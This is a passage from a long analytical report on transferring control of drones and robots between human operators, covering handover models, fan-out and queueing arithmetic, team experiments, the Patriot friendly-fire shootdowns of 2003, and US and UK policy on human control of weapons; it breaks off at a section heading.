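If half of all crew members are that sleepy, and each person's sleepiness in a two-person briefing is independent of the other's, at least one of them is over the threshold in 75% of briefings. But the crews rated their own general sleepiness, and nobody measured how well they handed over. The Air Force also retired the Predator in 2018, so these figures don't show the rate among today's crews.

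Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue but add handovers. In the debate over junior doctors' hours in hospitals, opponents of shorter shifts said that patients would lose continuity of care. Patterson replies in Ohio State University's *strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals* that people need better techniques for the changeover, which isn't itself the problem.

A simple model shows how much each side of the argument matters. Suppose each handover causes h mistakes on average, and fatigue causes mistakes at a rate of kt per hour after t hours on shift. On a long mission with shifts of s hours, the number of mistakes per hour is about

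h/s + ks/2

which is lowest when s = √(2h/k). With h = 0.05 and k = 0.001, the best shift is 10 hours and the crews make 0.01 mistakes per hour. If better briefings halve h, the best shift falls to about 7 hours and mistakes fall by 29%. Most of this comes from the briefings, since keeping the 10-hour shift would still cut mistakes by 25%. The numbers are invented, and real fatigue also depends on the time of night and on days off, which a squadron short of people can't easily provide.

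### Choosing among the remedies

The strongest evidence for a structured briefing comes from hospitals. I-PASS, a handover programme for junior doctors, uses a fixed sequence of topics that includes outstanding actions and ends with the receiver summarising the case in their own words. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced it, while spoken handovers took about as long as before. The programme also included training and feedback, and the study had no control group, so the fall can't be attributed to the structure alone.

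In drone crews, it is probably better for the receiver to summarize the handover than to repeat each item. Word-for-word read-back suits a radio frequency or an altitude, where a single wrong digit matters. It is a poor test of whether the receiver understands why a fuel pump is overheating, because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it.

The only support for overlapping crews is the example of mission control. An extra hour for each eight-hour shift takes 12.5% more crew time, which a squadron like the one Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed would struggle to find. Air Combat Command has a more limited version, in which the pilot in command can keep the outgoing crew on to help with an emergency that is still in progress. It seems sensible to overlap crews only when something is already wrong.

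Written logs are easy to keep and let incoming crew members read ahead, but they help little if the important entry is in the wrong place, as happened at Piper Alpha. Crews also tend to log what happened and leave out what worried them, so logs work best alongside a conversation.

Banning crew changes during critical phases makes sense, though no study described here has measured its effect. Air Combat Command forbids a pilot changeover until the Global Hawk can fly by itself for the whole briefing and handover, unless operations require otherwise. In all four control rooms, people finished short critical activities before handing over. In one exceptional case, mission control delayed a handover for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

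A ban on changing crews during a malfunction shouldn't be absolute. A crew that has spent hours on a wrong explanation may need someone with a fresh view, and it will grow more tired the longer it waits for relief. The Global Hawk manual allows a change during a malfunction if the incoming crew fully understands the malfunction first.

All of these remedies except the ban can make the handover longer, and a pilot who is talking is not giving the aircraft full attention. At ten seconds an item, going through the outgoing Global Hawk pilot's guide takes nearly eight minutes. If something needs the pilot's attention once every two hours on average, the chance of it happening during that briefing is 6%, rising to 12% if the briefing lasts 16 minutes.

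Crews can lower these figures by handing over at a quiet moment and by having somebody else keep watch. The U.S. Air Force requires MQ-9 crews to change one position at a time, so that the sensor operator is still monitoring the aircraft while the outgoing and incoming pilots talk. This makes the changeover longer but leaves fewer moments when nobody is paying attention.

Crews can also leave out information that the incoming crew can see for itself. The ambulance dispatchers had the shortest handovers of the four workplaces, partly because a map showed where every ambulance was. They discussed locations mainly when the map was wrong, and mentioned things it couldn't show, such as a broken stretcher. A drone pilot could likewise skip the fuel figure that both pilots can read on the screen, and use the time to explain that the gauge has read 200 pounds too high since midnight.

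## Moving uncrewed vehicles from one operator to another

Operators also pass vehicles to each other in the middle of a shift, when both usually have other vehicles to supervise. A team might do this because one vehicle needs somebody's full attention, such as a drone following a truck through a town, or because one operator has too much to do while the person at the next console has little. Either can happen suddenly, so the operators rarely get the ten quiet minutes that a shift handover can have.

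### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to give it new instructions. If N is the neglect time and I the interaction time, and all the vehicles are alike,

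fan-out ≈ N / I + 1

Suppose a drone can search on its own for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. In those 90 seconds the operator can serve three other drones and return to the first just as it needs help, so the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4.

This works only if no two drones need help at the same time. When two do, one has to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a prediction of controller capacity has to include the waiting. MIT course slides on their study list three kinds of wait: for the interaction itself, for an operator who is busy with another vehicle, and for an operator who has lost track of the situation.

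In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including wait times lowered the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control (the fan-out) by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. The reduction was still 36% with highly automated vehicles that needed the operator only for exceptions. A predicted fan-out of 12 would fall to 4 in the worst case and to about 8 with the highly automated vehicles.

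A simple way to account for a wait of W each time a vehicle needs service is to calculate fan-out as N / (I + W) + 1. If each drone in the example also waits 30 seconds, the fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5. Reassigning a vehicle probably lengthens this wait for a while, because the new operator hasn't been following the vehicle.

### Six pilots and up to 15 drones

In a civil experiment, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimate with what pilots could do. The researchers built an interface for inspecting buildings with a fleet of drones. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the city with the drones moving through it. Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the interface and asked what the drones were doing and how the mission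 was going.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Using the theory in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 drones per pilot. They call this an upper bound because delays and poor video would make real interactions longer. Pilots' awareness of the drones' status had already fallen sharply at 10 drones, and one pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The lower output per drone at 15 drones may partly reflect a shortage of work, since the 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 available points. The simulation also produced more satellite-navigation failures in larger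 fleets. The averages are rough because only six pilots took part.

A pilot using FleetScape can fly only one drone by hand, while the others continue automatically. Every view marks that drone as manual. An earlier version automatically turned the model and followed the selected drone, but pilots lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom. There was no second pilot, so all of these transfers are between a pilot and automation.

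Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building. This could also help a team, because an operator could hand over all the drones around one building instead of picking them out one by one, and the new operator would have only one place to understand.

### The plan to fly several Predators at once

The US Air Force similarly tried to use its pilots more efficiently. In the 2000s it developed a ground station for "multi-aircraft control", from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. Its 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* included multi-aircraft control in its plans to save manpower. Much of a surveillance flight is uneventful, so one pilot could look after several aircraft and hand off any that needed action to a pilot who had no other aircraft to fly.

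Suppose each of four aircraft needs a pilot's full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least one will need it 34% of the time, but two or more only 5% of the time. One pilot for the group and one in reserve would therefore be enough about 95% of the time, and the Air Force would need two pilots instead of four.

But the aircraft may not be independent. If all four are supporting the same ground operation or flying towards the same storm, they may all need attention at once. The plan also adds transfers. An aircraft that needs action for half an hour at a time, four times in a 20-hour flight, changes hands eight times if it goes back to the first pilot after each period, and four of those transfers come just as it starts to need action.

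The reserve pilot would have to understand the aircraft's surroundings very quickly. Fern and Shively addressed this problem in *Designing Airspace Displays to Support Rapid Immersion for UAS Handoffs* (2011). Watching the quiet aircraft beforehand would also help, but the reserve pilot would then no longer be free for other work, which would reduce the saving.

The Air Force retired the Predator before multi-aircraft control became the normal way to fly it. Wang, Lewis and Chien still put the requirement at three operators per aircraft in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010).

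### Separate queues or a shared pool

A team can give each operator a fixed set of vehicles, or let any operator serve any vehicle from a shared pool. If moving a vehicle costs nothing, queueing theory favours the pool. Suppose each of two operators receives 0.8 requests per unit of time and can serve 1. Each is then busy for a share ρ = 0.8 of the time. With separate queues, the average wait before service is

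ρ / (1 − ρ) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

and with one shared queue it is

ρ² / (1 − ρ²) = 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78

where the unit is the average time that a service takes. For 30-second services, the pool cuts the average wait from two minutes to 53 seconds. It does so because no request waits for one operator while the other is idle.

Changing operators takes time, though. In a pool of two, a vehicle's next request goes to the other operator about half the time. If each change adds h to the service, the average service time becomes s = 1 + h/2, and the average wait becomes

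s × (ρs)² / (1 − (ρs)²)

This reaches 4, the same as with separate queues, when s is about 1.106, which makes h about 0.21. If each service takes 30 seconds, that is about six seconds, barely long enough for the new operator to find the drone on the map. If h reaches 0.5, requests arrive as fast as the pair can serve them and the queue grows without limit.

The break-even cost depends heavily on how busy the operators are.

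| Requests per operator | Wait, separate queues | Wait, shared queue | Handoff cost that erases the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.26 | 0.10 |

Handoffs have to be quickest when the operators are busiest, which is also when they would most like to share the work.

These results assume that requests arrive at random and at a steady average rate, regardless of how many vehicles are waiting. They also assume that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short services and a few long ones, both with and without the handoff time. Operators are assumed to be equally fast, take requests in order of arrival, and never drop one. The assumption about arrivals is the least realistic, because a drone waiting for help rarely asks for more. Real queues would probably be shorter than those in the table, especially at high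 workloads.

Handoffs in a pool can be slower if requests go back to the vehicle's last operator whenever possible. If only one service in five involves a change of operator, the break-even handoff time rises to 0.53 units, or 16 seconds in the example. A team could also get most of the benefit of a pool by keeping fixed assignments and moving a few vehicles when the workload becomes uneven. Suppose one operator gets 0.95 requests per unit of time and the other 0.65. The average wait over all requests is 12 units. Moving enough vehicles to give each operator 0.8 requests per unit of time reduces the wait to 4 units, and a full pool would reduce it by only another 2.2.

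All of this assumes that the vehicles are independent. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two robots pushing a box together took up all of one operator's attention. If different operators control the two robots, the operators have to find each other and coordinate. Giving both robots to one person makes the work easier, which is a separate reason to reassign a vehicle, even if the workloads become less equal.

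### Pairs of people sharing 24 robots

Several experiments have compared letting operators share a pool of robots with assigning each robot to one operator, using a simulated search for disaster victims, a civil task. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011), pairs of people searched with 24 robots. In some pairs each person controlled 12, and in others both could control all 24. Some pairs set the robots' routes by hand, while others had robots that planned their own.

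Automatic route planning improved performance, but sharing made no clear difference. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes the effects of team organisation in this design as "equivocal". In an earlier experiment with hand-set routes, pairs with fixed assignments searched slightly larger areas but did not find more victims (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009, *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*).

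Wang and colleagues examined the 30 pairs who shared the robots. Nobody told these pairs how to divide the work. Eleven controlled all the robots jointly, twelve split them, and seven used a mixture. The joint pairs found more victims than the split pairs, but the comparison isn't fair because eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the twelve split pairs. Automatic route planning alone raised the average from 12.3 victims to 15.9. Joint pairs still found more victims per area searched in an analysis that accounted for this difference. However, they missed more of the victims that appeared on their cameras.

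Some other results suggest that the pairs lost track of who was doing what. When they set routes by hand, they never gave several of the robots an order during the 25-minute session. (The paper gives the average as 4.26 in one place and 3.13 in another.) People who shared robots deleted nearly half of the marks they had put on the map for victims, while people who had their own robots deleted about 16%. Some of the deleted marks may have been duplicates, and others may have been badly placed.

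*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports a similar experiment with 24 pairs of people. The software stopped each person from controlling a robot that their partner was already using.

| Average result | Shared pool | Fixed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking | 178 s | 53 s |
| Time spent steering robots by hand | 1,055 s | 1,167 s |
| Marks deleted | 8.3 | 6.0 |

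The two kinds of team found similar numbers of victims, but people in pools reported a lower workload, although they spent two more minutes talking. The gap between partners in the number of victims found was also larger in pools, which suggests that the stronger partner took on more of the work. A computer model of the experiment, in *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots*, improved significantly when it included partners backing each other up in this way.

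The same experiment suggests that abrupt switches slow people down. In some sessions, software warned people who had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot, then moved them to another five seconds later. People with fixed halves took an average of 129 seconds to mark a victim after it appeared on camera when the software forced them to switch, 103 seconds without any prompting, and 88 seconds when the software only suggested a switch. Gao and colleagues think the forced switch interrupted people's work and made them take time to get their bearings again. Some participants called it annoying.

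Teams can also divide work by type of task. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) compared "divisional" teams of three, in which each member can do every kind of task, with "functional" teams of specialists. Divisional teams coped better when task arrivals were uncertain, but performed worse overall. With specialists, a vehicle may have to be transferred to another operator whenever its task changes, even if nobody is overloaded.

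Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and a search robot can stop safely while people work out who controls it. None of the experiments measured how long a single handoff took, so they give no value for h, which determines whether a pool is worthwhile. A military team would have to measure it with its own operators and consoles.

### Vehicles that nobody is watching

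When two operators share a pool of drones, each can believe that the other is looking after a particular drone. A second operator can notice problems that the first would miss, but sharing can increase the number missed if each operator relaxes because the other is there. Suppose a careful operator working alone notices 80% of problems in time and misses 20%. Two operators who each notice 80%, independently of each other, together miss only 4%. If each relaxes and notices only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the careful operator working alone. In this example, sharing stops helping once each operator's rate falls below about 55%.

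With fixed assignments, the danger comes during the transfer. The sender may cross a drone off their list as soon as they offer it, while the receiver is too busy to see the offer. The rule in the U.S. Navy's spoken exchange works here too. The sender keeps the drone until they see that the receiver has accepted it. The console can also list any drone that has gone longer than usual without attention. This would catch a forgotten drone in a pool, where there may be no transfer to confirm.

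### Two operators tasking one vehicle

Software can ensure that a vehicle obeys only one station at a time, but two operators who control it in turn can still undo each other's work. Suppose one operator sends a drone to check a bridge and then turns to another drone. Her colleague sees that nobody is using the first drone and sends it to a farm. Each order is valid when the drone receives it. The first operator still believes the drone is on its way to the bridge, and may tell a convoy commander that a drone is checking the bridge.

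A lock like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment wouldn't prevent this, because the first operator had already moved on. That lock also didn't stop two people from marking the same victim. Similarly, two operators could send different drones to the same bridge, which would waste one drone and might bring both into the same airspace. Displaying who gave each drone its current order and why would help, as would alerting that person when somebody replaces the order. Locking the drone until it finishes the task would also work, but then nobody could use it for something more urgent.

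### Orders from the previous owner

An operator can also take over a vehicle that is still carrying out its previous operator's orders. Suppose an operator gives a drone three places to visit, then hands it to a colleague, who adds a truck as the next stop. After visiting the truck, the drone returns to the old list and flies towards the second place, through airspace that has since closed. Everyone knows that the new operator has control authority, but the drone is following a plan that the new operator may never have seen.

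If a second pilot joined, FleetScape's design could make it easy for them to miss that a drone is following a custom route. A pilot can set such a route for a drone, which returns to automatically inspecting the nearest surface when it finishes. The interface shows the drone's progress along the route only while the drone is selected. The pilot who set the route will probably remember it, but a colleague who received the drone would have to select it to find out.

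Cancelling every order at the moment of transfer is unsafe as a default, because the drone might be climbing over a hill. Keeping every order caused the trouble in the example. A reasonable compromise is to let the current manoeuvre finish and hold the later orders until the new operator accepts them. The console would have to show those orders during the transfer, and a new operator in a hurry might accept the whole list without reading it. The outgoing operator should delete finished and outdated orders first, because a short list is more likely to be read carefully.

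Orders held in a control station need to be cleared as well as those on the vehicle's own list. In the Army's Shadow accident, a station's pending engine-kill command reached the wrong drone. Clearing only the vehicle's list would have left that command in place.

### An F-22 pilot directs a drone

The US Air Force is now extending the job of supervising drones to fighter pilots. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, while both were in the air, which was a first according to Trevithick (2026) in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. The YFQ-44A is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a type of drone the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The service aims to have 500 combat-ready drones of this type by 2032, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

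According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In a similar test the year before, which Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in November 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface to order a different drone to fly a specific mission profile.

News reports use "control" in different senses. Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* (2026), a Czech article, first reports that the pilot took over control of the drone, then explains that the pilot did not take over flying it and only decided what it should do. These statements can both be true because they concern different functions. The pilot had authority over the drone's tasks, while the onboard software had authority over its flight path.

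Neither Stassis nor ExecutiveGov reports who had authority over the drone's tasks before or after the F-22 pilot. A ground crew seems most likely, because Centrum.cz reports that crewed fighters flew with these drones in the summer of 2026 without controlling them, and that the Air Force tested portable ground control stations in August. Stassis and ExecutiveGov also don't mention whether the pilot had to accept control, whether anyone on the ground could override the pilot, or what the drone would have done if the link had failed. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force has not disclosed the specific manoeuvres and tasks or details of the autonomy software. The test is evidence that a fighter pilot can direct one drone, but not that crews can reliably pass such a drone between them.

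The F-22 has one seat, and its pilot already has an aircraft to fly. The Air Force planned to give the pilot a tablet for controlling the drones, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. If an instruction takes 10 seconds to enter and keeps a drone busy for two minutes, the simple fan-out formula gives 13 drones per pilot. If flying the fighter leaves only a fifth of the pilot's time for the tablet, each instruction takes 50 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3.4. In a dogfight, the pilot may have no time for the tablet.

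Somebody else would then have to take control of the drones, perhaps another F-22 pilot who is just as busy, or a ground crew with a slower link. The same happens if the fighter runs low on fuel and has to leave. A broad instruction such as "patrol this area" has no natural end, so a drone could go on obeying a pilot who has already landed. Giving every instruction an expiry time would limit this, provided the drone has something safe to do when the time runs out.

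## Who is responsible for an engagement when control changes hands

A drone that keeps patrolling for a pilot who has already landed wastes fuel. If its unfinished orders include permission to fire, someone has to know who gave that permission and whether it is still valid.

An engagement, the use of a weapon against a particular target, takes at least five steps:

- identifying an object, or deciding what it is
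- selecting it as the target
- authorising the attack, or giving permission for it
- releasing the weapon, which means sending the command that fires it
- aborting, or stopping the attack before or after release

A different person or machine can be in charge of each step of an engagement. The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, divides these steps even inside one vehicle. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant fires. A battalion command centre directs several of these crews. The software classifies each object on the radar, and in one of its modes it can also fire.

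Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing therefore refuses permission in semi-automatic mode but gives it in automatic mode. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

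### A strike that changes hands halfway

In an invented example, an armed drone passes from a station called North to one called South between authorisation and release.

| Time | Event | Whose commands the drone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | North's crew identifies a truck carrying rockets and proposes a strike | North |
| 14:02:00 | A commander authorises the strike | North |
| 14:03:10 | South takes control, and North's crew keeps watching the video | South |
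| 14:04:00 | The truck parks beside a clinic | South |
| 14:05:00 | South's crew releases the weapon | South |
| 14:05:25 | The weapon hits the truck | South |

Everyone knows who controls the drone, but the commander's permission can be read in at least three ways. It may cover only North's crew, any crew that controls the drone, or a strike on that truck while it is on the open road. South could fire without checking with the commander only under the second reading.

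South's crew should recheck the target, because they have the latest view and the last chance to hold fire. But they never saw the rockets, so North has to tell them how to recognise the truck. They should also report the clinic to the commander, who approved the strike without knowing about it.

The law of armed conflict requires attacks to be rechecked. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the UK but not the US, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend the attack.

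A permission gets less reliable with age. Suppose that events that would change the commander's mind happen at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance of at least one within t minutes of the authorisation is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/30)

After three minutes, the chance that the permission is outdated is 9.5%. To keep it below 2%, the permission would have to expire after 36 seconds, before South had control of the drone. A recheck works better than such a short limit. If South's crew checks again 15 seconds before release and notices 90% of changes, the chance of firing on an outdated permission falls to about 1.7%. The situation has a further 1.4% chance of changing during the weapon's 25-second flight, when the crew can respond only by aborting.

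Suppose people run out of the clinic at 14:05:05. South's crew sees them a second later because of the link delay. The abort command takes a second to arrive and the weapon then needs five seconds to steer towards empty ground, so South has to send the command by 14:05:19, 13 seconds after seeing the people. If only North's crew notices them and takes six seconds to tell South by radio, South has seven seconds left. North can't abort the strike itself because the drone no longer accepts its commands, and the commander may have the right to order an abort but no way to send the command directly.

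It seems best here to let anyone watching call for an abort, and to have South's crew act on the call before asking why. If the abort is a mistake, they lose a truck. The same rule would be dangerous in missile defence, where a mistaken abort could kill the people under the incoming missile.

Even people with clear authority to stop an engagement may not use it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that, for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off or cease fire. By the end of that time, someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

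### A Tornado in self-defence

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, hit late on 22 March (UTC) as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They interrogated it electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

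The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence without asking anyone, so the same crew controlled every step except the software's initial classification. The inquiry used "autonomous" to describe the battery's limited communications. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

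According to Bertuccelli's slides, automatic mode is believed to have been in use during the shootdowns. This is doubtful for the Tornado, because in the British inquiry's account the crew decided to fire and then launched. The inquiry is the stronger source because it had witness statements from US and British personnel.

The two governments also explained the accident differently. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed that failure too, but added the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Whoever set those criteria had based them on missiles available worldwide instead of the known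 threat from Iraq, a decision that shaped the identification long before the crew saw the symbol.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before a Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

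On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. A second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. According to Central Command's summary of the investigation, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made both batteries and the command centre increasingly confident that a missile was incoming.

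The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot what it meant. The first available launcher fired, and White died.

Other accounts of the order differ. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relied on unnamed sources for a television investigation. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* is a weak source because it is an unofficial rewrite of a news story, but it directly quotes Central Command's summary.

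| Account | What the command centre ordered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Launchers to ready | Automatic engagement |
| Riggs | Launchers up to operate | An "automated launch" of two missiles |
| Central Command, as the Washington Post paraphrased it | The launch of two missiles | No explanation of the firing sequence |
| Central Command, as NBC News Clone quotes it | The battery to "launch status" | Two missiles launched, after a breach of procedure |

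The Washington Post's version suggests an intentional order to fire. Hawley and Riggs both describe an order that set off an automatic launch, and the quotation fits their accounts better than it fits the newspaper's paraphrase. It also fits how automatic mode works, since only standby was preventing the software from firing. Most likely, a person triggered the launch by returning the launchers to ready, which let the software fire without anyone deciding at that moment to fire.

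This can't be known for certain because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the war's friendly-fire incidents.

In the notation used earlier, nobody held A for the release step during standby. The order gave A to the software, while the tactical director believed that people still had it. The effect of "ready" depended on a mode he was not thinking about, much as the effect of the lever's middle position at Nogales depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

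### Could anyone have stopped it?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Her statement may be compatible with the board's recommendation, because a board can recommend a reprimand that nobody issues.

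According to NBC News Clone, White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. Riggs adds that the soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

It is also unclear whether the check would have helped. The Washington Post and Riggs describe crews who mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley describes a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, the speed on the screen may not have been the speed of any real object.

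A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. Riggs's sources say that White's lead aircraft also appeared there as a ballistic missile and that the battery had orders to launch. Its officers waited to look more closely at the flight data, and the aircraft survived. A separate human decision at the release step apparently saved a life, though people might have died because of the wait if the missile had been real.

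The chance that an apparent missile was a friendly aircraft gave crews a stronger reason to wait before firing than their training did. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four false missiles would appear alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. The Board found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

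After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came. In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes how satellite radio can shorten the wait for permission by linking battalions to the higher headquarters that hold this authority.

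### What US and UK policy require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It keeps the 2012 version's rules on showing the system's status and switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must break off or get further operator input.

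The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often say it does. Its rule on system status would have been useful on 2 April. A notice on the command centre's display that ready launchers would fire automatically might have been enough.

UK policy is similar in this respect. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. The policy also calls for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

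Neither policy settles what happens to the truck strike at 14:03:10. Even if South's console were easy to read and both crews exercised judgement, they could disagree about whether the permission had passed to South. Neither policy sets a general rule for when a permission expires, who rechecks the target after a transfer, or whether the crew that gave up control may order an abort. Forces can answer these questions in their rules of engagement and local orders, which they mostly keep secret.

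A broad requirement can also have little effect. Hawley says that US air and missile defence systems operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### A gap in responsibility, or too many people to blame?

Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Matthias applied this to machines that learn, because their makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what they do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. He rejected the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because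 a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible.

People made every decision in the truck strike, so it has no gap of this kind. Responsibility is still hard to assign because the commander, North's crew and South's crew each made part of the decision.

The F/A-18 case is closer to Sparrow's argument, because the tactical director did not intend to fire and punishing software is pointless. But Patriot followed fixed rules, and Hawley had warned in 1992 that the Army would run into trouble if it relied on automatic mode. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that his paper had "predicted everything that happened". Leaders who could have foreseen this kind of accident can reasonably be held responsible for taking the risk. Sparrow's argument would be stronger for a weapon that changed its behaviour through learning after its last test.

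Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In the truck strike, the nearest operators would be South's crew, who relied on other people's work when they pressed the button.

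The board's recommended reprimand for the tactical director fits Elish's description. The outcomes fit less well, because Central Command publicly declined to discipline anyone over either aircraft. Elish's warning about blame also does not excuse every operator. If South's crew saw the clinic and fired anyway, they would deserve a share of the blame.

Armed forces commonly hold that the commander remains responsible throughout. According to a US Army maxim, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. This rule works well for the transfer at 14:03:10, because the commander who authorised the strike is responsible for it whichever crew controls the drone. It also gives the commander a reason to make the permission clear.

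But there may be more than one commander. In 2003 the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries. The reply also leaves open whether South's pilot should look at the truck again. A force needs to assign the recheck to a particular crew and hold a commander responsible for the result.

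### Two proposals from 2026

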